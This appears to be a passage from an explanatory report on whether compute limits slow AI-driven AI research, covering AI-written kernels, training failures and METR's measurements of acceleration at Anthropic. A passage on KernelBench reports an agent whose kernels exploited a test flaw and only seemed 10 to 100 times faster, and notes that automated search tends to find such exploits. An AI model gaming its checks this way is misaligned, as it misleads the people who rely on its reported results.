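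People already change what they work on when compute is scarce or labor gets cheaper. Researchers who surveyed academics about their access to compute told AIhub that those with few chips had chosen subfields and projects that need less compute. Their account may overstate how easily people adapt, because researchers who could not find such a project may have left for companies. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because AI can lead people to take on different tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

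Chips can move between projects quickly too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This example doesn't show whether researchers could switch to work that needs very few chips.

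### The directions that interviewees named

One of Forethought's interviewees expected large gains from scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. Developers can improve scaffolding without training a model. OpenAI improved the scaffolding around GPT-5.6 in 2026, partly by managing long contexts better and avoiding repeated work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol made several of its recent efficiency gains autonomously, though these include improvements to the software that runs the model as well as to the scaffolding.

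Testing changes to scaffolding can take a lot of compute. If an agent succeeds on about half of its tasks, a developer needs nearly 10,000 attempts with each version to reliably detect a gain of two percentage points. At half a chip-hour per attempt, comparing two versions takes nearly 10,000 chip-hours, almost ten times as much as direction A. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed, but scaffolding takes little compute only when the gains are large or the tasks are short. Some scaffolds also work by calling the model more often, which increases the compute needed for every later use.

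The same interviewee suggested fine-tuning many specialized models, because they thought fine-tuning lacked talent more than compute. Agents can do some of this work. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of evidence on automated research, gives results from PostTrainBench, which compares agents with people at improving open models. The best agents achieved gains of 25–28%, against 51% for people. But the interviewee's claim about compute dates from March 2024, before developers greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Small fine-tuning jobs still need little compute, but the post-training that has produced the largest recent gains needs a lot.

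The boldest suggestion was to use most of the workforce to generate training data. Many copies of a model would work together on a problem, and the developer would train the next model to imitate their combined output. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on data that models generated themselves, an approach that works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. The labor savings can be large. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used AI to make about 1,000 training environments, far more than he could have built alone.

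But generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. A model with *N* weights uses about 2*N* operations to write a word fragment and 6*N* to train on one. If the developer keeps one draft in ten, each fragment it keeps takes about 20*N* operations to produce, more than three times the 6*N* needed to train on it once. Generating a discussion among several models before each answer would take still more.

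Theory needs very little compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland list it among the areas that automated researchers could pursue without compute-heavy experiments, along with interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The μP rules for hyperparameter transfer came from theory, though researchers still had to train larger models to find out where the rules failed. So far, little evidence suggests that companies have redirected agents toward conceptual work. In OpenAI's breakdown of what its researchers use agents for, every category grew from January to August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

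Better experiment design would reduce the compute that compute-heavy directions need. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that testing more variables in each experiment would speed up research by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, and that wasting less compute would speed it up by a factor of 1.2 to 2. They expect more from changing how teams share chips. A company might give its most important team only 20% of its chips, because the team would leave a larger share idle while it wrote code. If the coding took almost no time, the team could use all the chips and run its experiments up to five times as fast. Other projects would have to wait, so they estimate a smaller overall speedup, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

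The agents described earlier, which saved compute by predicting results and reducing noise, partly support the case for better design. At OpenAI, though, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This suggests that researchers have so far used more plentiful labor to run more experiments, whereas under the redesign view they would run fewer, better ones. It does not show that the experiments became less informative, because the company's compute had also grown.

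A company could also reduce its need for large experiments by aiming for a smaller model. The proposer of the slow-corporations argument suggests a final training run of about 10²⁵ operations, small enough to allow many experiments near that size. The company might then use a thousandth of the training compute it otherwise would, a difference the proposer equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times today's pace of progress, the company would make up the difference in less than three months. At three times today's pace, it would take almost a year and a half, and techniques that work only in larger models would remain out of reach.

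### Why developers might not change direction

Research directions that need little compute may run out quickly. Suppose each further 1% from direction B takes twice as much labor as the one before. With labor at $1 an hour, the first three cost $220, $420 and $820. Direction A provides 1% for about $673, so B is cheaper only for the first two. If labor became ten times cheaper again, B would be cheaper for four more. This pattern fits Researcher 4's forecast of a fast start followed by much slower progress, and the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI speeds up work that can yield only limited gains.

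AI labor also uses chips, but Forethought's interviewers told their subjects to ignore this. In the example, B is better than A only if an AI system uses less than about 1.7 chip-hours to do an hour's worth of human labor. Estimates fall both above and below that figure. Chan and colleagues think a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach that level, if they take the same compute to run as today's systems. That probably means about one chip per researcher. At one chip-hour per hour of labor, B gives 1.6 times as much improvement as A for the same chips.

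Today's agents look more expensive. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were using over $7,000. Its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. These figures imply an average of nearly $40 per agent-hour, or more. An agent would have to do about 11 hours of human work per hour to make B worthwhile, or fewer if running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges.

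Developers might prefer to spend the proceeds of cheap labor on more chips. One of Forethought's interviewees expected companies to put AI agents on whatever work earned the most money, then buy compute with the earnings. A participant in the 25 interviews suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, and a company that believed this would want as many chips as it could get. Leading developers told Albergotti that they worried they had bought too little compute (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

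A developer can buy more chips, at least from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that organizations other than the leading developers held much of the world's AI compute. Increasing the world's total takes longer. Epoch AI notes that beyond a certain scale, companies need new data centers and chip factories, which take several years to build. If automated researchers became plentiful within months, a developer could outbid other users for existing chips, but it would have to find work for most of its new researchers long before the new factories opened.

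## AI-written kernels, training infrastructure and debugging

A developer waiting for new chip factories can try to get more experiments out of the chips it already has. Even well-run training often uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Using more of that capacity takes a lot of skilled programming but little compute, so it is an obvious job for automated researchers.

### What a kernel does

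A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A training run repeats the same kernels millions of times, so a small inefficiency in one wastes a lot of chip time.

Some kernels are limited by arithmetic and others by memory traffic. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so a good kernel mainly has to keep the arithmetic units busy. When the chip adds two long lists of numbers, it does one operation per pair and spends nearly all its time fetching and storing data.

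Combining kernels, which engineers call fusion, can reduce this traffic. Suppose a model applies three simple operations in a row to a long list. Three separate kernels would each read the list from main memory and write it back, for a total of six transfers. A single kernel that performs all three operations needs only two, because it reads and writes the list once, so it can run up to three times as fast. FlashAttention is a sophisticated example of fusion.

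### Splitting a run across chips

The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers must split the model across many chips. They can divide each matrix multiplication among several chips, or give each chip a few of the layers and pass the text through the chips in sequence. They also run many copies of this setup, feed each copy different text, and combine the results before every update.

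All of this creates waiting. In a line of chips, the last one has nothing to do until the first batch of text reaches it, and the first one runs out of work before the last has finished. If there are *p* groups of layers and each update uses *m* batches, the idle share of the time is roughly

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight groups and eight batches, the chips are idle 47% of the time. Increasing the number of batches to 56 cuts this to 11%, but more batches per update can make training less efficient in other ways. Finding the best arrangement is a large engineering problem, and the answer depends on both the model and the cluster.

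### The ceiling on utilization

Utilization measures how much of the chips' capacity goes into the arithmetic that the model needs:

utilization = useful operations per second ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment, so a model with 100 billion weights that trains on two million fragments a second does 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. If it runs on 3,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 40% of their capacity, a share called utilization. Meta reported utilization of 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model.

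Raising utilization from 40% to 60% lets the same chips run 1.5 times as many experiments. A developer can make that gain only once. Perfect software would reach 100% utilization and run 2.5 times as many experiments as at 40%, but real software will fall short of that because chips have to exchange data.

Unlike extra chips, higher utilization also shortens runs that cannot use more chips. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% would cut a three-month training run to two months. Few other ways to loosen the compute limit directly reduce the longest wait.

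Better optimizers and model designs reduce the number of operations needed for training, because the model learns more from each one. The chip's peak speed doesn't limit these savings. Less precise arithmetic raises that peak, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. But a developer has to do training runs to check that the model still learns properly.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% gain

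Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs by repeatedly editing them. An engineer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, it then goes through a loop:

1. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
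2. Language models propose changes. Google uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to explore many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more considered suggestions.
3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator checks and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the database. The system keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

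One of its targets was a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster. Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, because the rest of the training took as long as before. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the training time and becomes *k* times as fast, training time falls by

p × (1 − 1/k)

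With *k* at 1.23, the second factor is 0.187, so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. An infinitely fast replacement would have saved only about 5%.

The table gives the speedup of the whole run from faster kernels, for kernels that take up different shares of its running time. The middle column uses a kernel speedup of 2.32x, which a newer Google system achieved on a set of production kernels.

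| Share of training time | Kernels 1.23 times as fast | Kernels 2.32 times as fast | Kernels infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.0 |

A 1% gain is still worth having because it saves about a day on a 100-day run. Google DeepMind also reported that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. When optimization needs so much less expert effort, a developer can optimize kernels that would never have justified an engineer's time.

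AlphaEvolve's other early results include a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity and a speedup of up to 32.5% for an implementation of FlashAttention. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. The gain in Gemini's training came from the faster kernel, not from this algorithm.

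A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company now regularly used the system in designing its AI chips, called TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Klarna's gain was probably so much larger than Gemini's 1% because Google had already tuned its software heavily. If so, leading AI developers should expect gains closer to Google's.

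### More kernels, for more kinds of chip

MaxKernel uses language models to rewrite TPU kernels with feedback from the compiler. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports an average 2.32-fold speedup over human-written versions of eight production kernels. On a broader set of 50 tasks, the average speedup was 1.58-fold. These gains are much larger than AlphaEvolve's 23%, but their effect on training still depends on the share of training time those kernels take.

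Meta's main problem is the number of kernels it needs. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at the company, describes a system that writes kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models. These models run on Nvidia chips, AMD chips and Meta's own, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one of these platforms. KernelEvolve cuts this to hours. In the best case, its kernels ran 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a library for neural networks.

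Missing kernels can be worse than slow ones. If a new chip has no kernel for one minor data-preparation step, Meta must either do that step on a separate machine, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a response that has to arrive within 100, or wait until someone writes the kernel before running the model on that chip. KernelEvolve can write kernels even for Meta's own chips, which language models did not learn about in training, because it looks up the chips' rules in a knowledge base.

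AI-written kernels can increase the supply of usable chips for an AI company short of compute. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one of the company's models running on AMD's MI355X chip, and wrote almost all the kernels itself (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The company had estimated that such work would take up to 12 months. Li Dan of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that, according to Anthropic's Tom Brown, an engineer left Claude to tune the AMD chips over a weekend and found on Monday that performance had kept improving. Anthropic plans to deploy two gigawatts of AMD hardware.

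Prompt processing is the step in which a finished model reads the user's text, so this does not show that Claude could move a large training run to new chips equally fast. Such a run also has to work across thousands of chips. But if developers can port software in days, they can buy whatever chips are available instead of competing for one brand.

OpenAI's latest public example also concerns finished models. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, says a new mode of GPT-6 Astra writes up to eight times as fast as the standard one, and quotes OpenAI's head of inference on the model's skill at writing kernels. Faster writing would help automated researchers think faster, and it could shorten reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts. The speedup does not mean that each chip produces eight times as much text, because developers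 can often speed up individual responses by having each chip serve fewer users at a time.

### A 52-fold speedup on a small model

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Data Science Dojo, a training company, gives a later figure of 69.61× for Claude Mythos 5.

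Code can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so if the whole 52-fold speedup had come from using the same chip more fully, with the same arithmetic, the starting code could have used at most 1.9%. Either the original code was very inefficient, or Claude also found ways to do less work. A frontier training run that starts at 40% utilization has much less unused capacity. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, and considers the comparison between models more informative than the size of the speedup.

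That comparison is impressive because the models went from slightly below a skilled person to far above one in less than a year, but it covers only work with a fixed goal and a quick test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still judged the newer model to be well below its human researchers and engineers overall.

### Controlled tests of kernel writing

Developers choose which successes to announce, so benchmarks give a fairer picture of what models can do. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 PyTorch programs, ranging from single operations to complete model designs, and asked language models to write faster kernels for them. Their measure is

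fast_p = share of tasks where the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and writes six correct kernels. If three of the six are faster than the baseline, and one of those three is more than twice as fast, fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 10%.

At first, models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of kernel-writing tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). On short sequences of operations, where fusion can help, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch 36% of the time with a single attempt. Ten rounds of feedback from running the code raised this to 72%. Much of the poor early performance therefore came from having too few chances to test and revise, and automated researchers would have many.

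The tests were also easy to fool. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its agent had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's on KernelBench tasks. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels did not do the calculation. The test computed the correct answer first and could then give a kernel the same memory for its output, with the answer still in it. A kernel that did almost nothing passed the check and appeared extremely fast. One tester found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was actually three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its claims.

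An automated search makes this problem worse, because it tries thousands of programs and keeps whichever scores best. If even one in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test, the search will probably find it and build on it. Developers therefore have to work on the evaluator as well as the kernels. But a kernel is easier to check than most research results, because developers can compare its output on fresh inputs with that of a slow but trusted program.

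An AI-written kernel is useful only if it beats compiled PyTorch, because PyTorch's compiler already fuses operations automatically without AI. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which tightened the original correctness tests, found that language models rarely beat the compiled version when arithmetic was the limit. They did better against uncompiled PyTorch when memory traffic was the limit and fusion could reduce it. Large matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training and are mostly limited by arithmetic, so the easiest gains are partly in other operations.

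Newer systems do much better than the early models. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. It describes a system that led three public rankings of Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench in November 2026. The system's agents started with only a PyTorch description of each problem, and on 209 problems their kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions. That is well above what models achieved in 2025, although a benchmark's reference versions may leave more room for improvement than a leading company's production code.

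Dumoulin also found a small version of the bottleneck at issue in this dispute. A language model read an archive of earlier kernels and gave each agent one direction to try, and more than a thousand agents worked at once. The rate of reliable measurements limited the search, not the number of agents, because every kernel must be timed on a real chip. A single fix to how the system restarted its tests raised that rate 3.6-fold, but measurement remained the bottleneck.

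### When training runs fail

Chips also sit idle when runs fail. Because all the chips in a large run contribute to every update, one faulty chip can stop thousands of others. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. Each failure wastes, on average, half the time between checkpoints plus the time it takes to fix the problem and restart:

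share of time lost ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + repair time) ÷ time between failures

Meta's unusually detailed count for Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta traced most of them to faulty hardware. Assuming ten-minute checkpoints and ten-minute repairs for illustration, the formula gives a loss of about 8%. If every repair took an hour, the loss would be about 35%.

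Meta kept the training run productive more than 90% of the time, and only three interruptions needed much manual work. Eliminating every failure would therefore have made the run at most 11% faster. Ordinary scripts had already provided most of the benefit, so an automated researcher could add little to a well-managed final training run.

Experiments probably waste more, because researchers keep changing the code and runs break in new ways that no script was written to handle. A bug that does not crash the run can be worse, since it wastes the whole experiment and may lead researchers to reject a good idea. Forethought's five interviewees disagreed widely about how much eliminating bugs would speed up experimental work, and little public data exists to settle the question.

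Anthropic describes an agent handling one such failure. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

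In incidents like this, the chip time may be worth much more than the labor. If 10,000 chips sit idle for two extra days, the developer loses 480,000 chip-hours, or nearly $1 million at $2 an hour. But one success doesn't show how often agents fail or make an outage worse by changing the wrong setting.

Anthropic has also tested this kind of judgment more systematically, using 129 moments from real sessions in which researchers were investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Each moment came just before the researcher went down a wrong path. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of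 the time. Such an agent would be useful for a second opinion when an investigation is stuck, but a developer would lose a lot by always following it.

### How far the gains can build on themselves

Gains from higher utilization end once it reaches 100%. In the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, going from 40% utilization to 100% would raise the ceiling on research speed from 5.7 times today's pace to about 14 times. At its recent growth rate, the world's chip capacity increases by the same factor of 2.5 in about nine months.

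Engineers have to repeat kernel optimization because developers keep changing chips. Meta's team says a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and forces engineers to redesign their kernels. Suppose a new chip starts at 25% utilization and people need six months to bring it to 50%. Automated researchers who finished in a week would give the developer up to twice as much useful compute for the rest of the six months. The gain would recur with each generation, but it would not grow.

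AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and speeds up their training, so it contributes to its own improvement in a limited way. This feedback loop would sustain an acceleration only if each improvement led to another at least as large. A 1% cut in training time makes the next Gemini only slightly better or slightly earlier, and each improvement to a kernel leaves less room for the next.

Gains can compound when faster kernels make new methods practical. A new model design usually has slow, untuned kernels, while the standard Transformer's kernels have been tuned for years. ASI-ARCH's new designs, for example, trained more slowly than DeltaNet, and some of that gap may have come from the software. If automated researchers could write good kernels for every design within hours, they could compare the designs fairly and adopt some that people would have rejected as too slow. Those designs might reduce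 the number of operations that training needs, and the ceiling on utilization does not limit that reduction. The designs would still have to perform well in larger runs.

Better chips could raise the ceiling. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its chip for running finished models, and Google has put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next TPUs. Each generation of chips could then run better AI systems to design the next. But a design improvement adds no compute until a factory has made the chips, so manufacturing limits how fast this loop can run.

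## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

If faster kernels, cheaper coding and better experiments are speeding up research, the companies that use them most should be improving their models faster. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies keep the relevant records secret. In August 2026, Anthropic let a small team from METR examine many of these records inside the company.

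### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic until late October and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

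The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

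The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of handling the data, and it is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

Adding scores from newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Those scores make it hard to maintain that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at the old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that one could argue this from released models alone.

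Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

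METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

Readers cannot check these last judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead, but not whether Anthropic needs fewer large experiments than before or expects to have enough chips for them.

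### Cotra's step from doubled progress to tenfold labor

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the public findings to estimate, in three steps, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute, since a model's capability depends on both. METR says that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose capability used to grow by two units a year, one from larger training runs and one from better algorithms. If it now grows by four units a year and training compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply the other three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If training compute used to supply only a third of the growth, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own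 range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

She assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, so progress grows with the square root of labor when compute stays on its old trend. Doubling algorithmic progress then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

The final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more and more labor. Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labor after several months is perhaps tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain. She means researchers doing everything ten times faster, since hiring ten times as many people would help much less. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

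The square root in the second step comes from a production function in which labor and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1. If they are complements, the same acceleration takes more labor. At ρ = −0.4, with equal weights on labor and compute, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would take 5 to 22 times the labor instead of 4 to 9. At ρ = −1, more labor alone could never more than double the speed of progress. METR's result doesn't determine the elasticity, because a larger increase in labor with a low elasticity fits it as well as a smaller increase with a high one. Telling these apart would require knowing how much effective labor and research compute Anthropic has gained.

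### Tadepalli's reply

Compute for experiments may also have grown. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate from training compute.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

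software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor and research compute are best read here as multiples of what the company would have had on its earlier trend, since the earlier pace already included ordinary growth in compute. Ten times the labor gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the software progress. Tripling research compute as well multiplies that by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, for a total of about 5.8 times.

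The formula also implies that if AI multiplies labor by *K*, the company should buy chips until compute has grown *K*-fold too. An extra chip adds progress in proportion to (labor ÷ compute)^0.55, so each one becomes more valuable when labor grows and returns to its original value once compute has grown by the same factor. Progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals *K*. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes directly from labor and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

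The calculation assumes that a company can always buy another chip at the same price. If chips get more expensive as the company buys more, or if it has to take them away from paying customers, it will add fewer chips than calculated, and AI's share will be higher. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his estimate that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research, which would raise AI's share too. The share would reach 80% this way only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli considers implausible because the company depends so heavily on allocating compute well.

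He does not show that Anthropic's research compute rose above its earlier trend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, but this spending includes serving customers and training final models. He argues from what a sensible company would have done, and the redacted data could show that Anthropic did something else.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be counting the same thing differently. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with both the added compute and the added productivity. Counting this way helps explain what caused the acceleration, but it does not show whether researchers found a way around the compute limit.

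### Avoiding the compute limit or paying to raise it

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to several combinations of labor and research compute. The last column divides the speed of progress by the compute.

| Labor | Research compute | Software progress | Progress per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
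| 2.2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

In the bottom three rows, algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, the low end of what Cotra thinks is needed to double capability growth. In the first of these rows, the company has the compute it would have had anyway and gets 2.5 times as much progress from it. This is the expected result if researchers plan experiments better, stop them earlier or replace them with predictions.

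In the row with 2.5 times as much of both inputs, each chip contributes as much progress as before. The company dealt with the compute limit by buying more chips. AI labor still helped, because the extra compute alone would have made progress only 1.5 times as fast. But the company could have achieved the full speedup by running 2.5 times as many experiments in the same way as before.

The difference would matter if the supply of chips stopped growing. A company that had learned to get 2.5 times as much from each chip would keep that advantage, while one that had sped up by buying more chips would have to start reorganizing to speed up further. Tadepalli concludes from this that rules restricting research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's 80% suggests.

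Quotations from Anthropic's staff fit the idea that the company has been running more experiments. Barlark quotes one researcher in METR's assessment who says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another who says researchers are now limited by ideas and compute, no longer by code. METR found no coming shortage of experiment compute, and Barlark gives Tadepalli's explanation that Anthropic can buy more. However, these are a handful of remarks from about fifteen interviews, and each experiment may be smaller when people run ten at once.

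### Eight times as much code

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration would be easier to settle if its gain in labor were known. The best-known internal figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

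Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose colleagues do not all agree with him, tried to work out how much the extra code speeds up research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. If research output combines code and other work in a Cobb–Douglas formula, then

speedup of researchers = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

which gives 8^0.5, or 2.8. This is the speedup of a researcher's work as a whole, so a value of 2.8 means AI is as useful as having everyone work 2.8 times as fast.

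Kwa gets a speedup between 2.75 and 2.91 whether coding and other research work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, researchers need mostly more thinking and fewer lines of code, so they spend less time coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend most of their time on it, and coding five times as fast is enough. Kwa's elasticity describes how a researcher divides her day and is separate from the elasticity between labor and compute.

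The larger uncertainty is how useful the extra code is. An earlier METR trial suggested that developers with AI write about 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable job, though the estimate was very rough. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the speedup to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little use because writing it now takes no effort. People at METR have built diagrams of a project's tasks and redone an entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa's final estimate is a speedup of about 2.5, excluding any help with work other than coding.

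Kwa's figure of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's tenfold, but it could still be compatible with METR's result. In Tadepalli's formula, 2.5 times the labor makes software progress 1.7 times as fast. If research compute was also three times the level its earlier trend predicted, progress would be 2.7 times as fast, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Kwa's data also end in June, and Anthropic had better models by October, so the increase in labor may have been larger by then. Code output alone can't show whether Anthropic gained a lot of labor, or a moderate amount of labor and a lot of chips.

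Surveys give only a rough idea of how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. The two assessments may differ partly because the survey asked about output on projects people would have worked on anyway, while Redwood's definition covers all of employees' work, including meetings.

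People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that its results were weak evidence because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. In METR's own 2026 survey, technical workers reported a median speedup of 3 times but a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, so the choice of question can change the answer by about a factor of two.

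Experiments on people avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. This is a good way to compare the labor that two models provide. But the study measured only active human time, so it leaves out time spent waiting for runs, which the sceptics say is what limits research.

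### OpenAI's experiment counts

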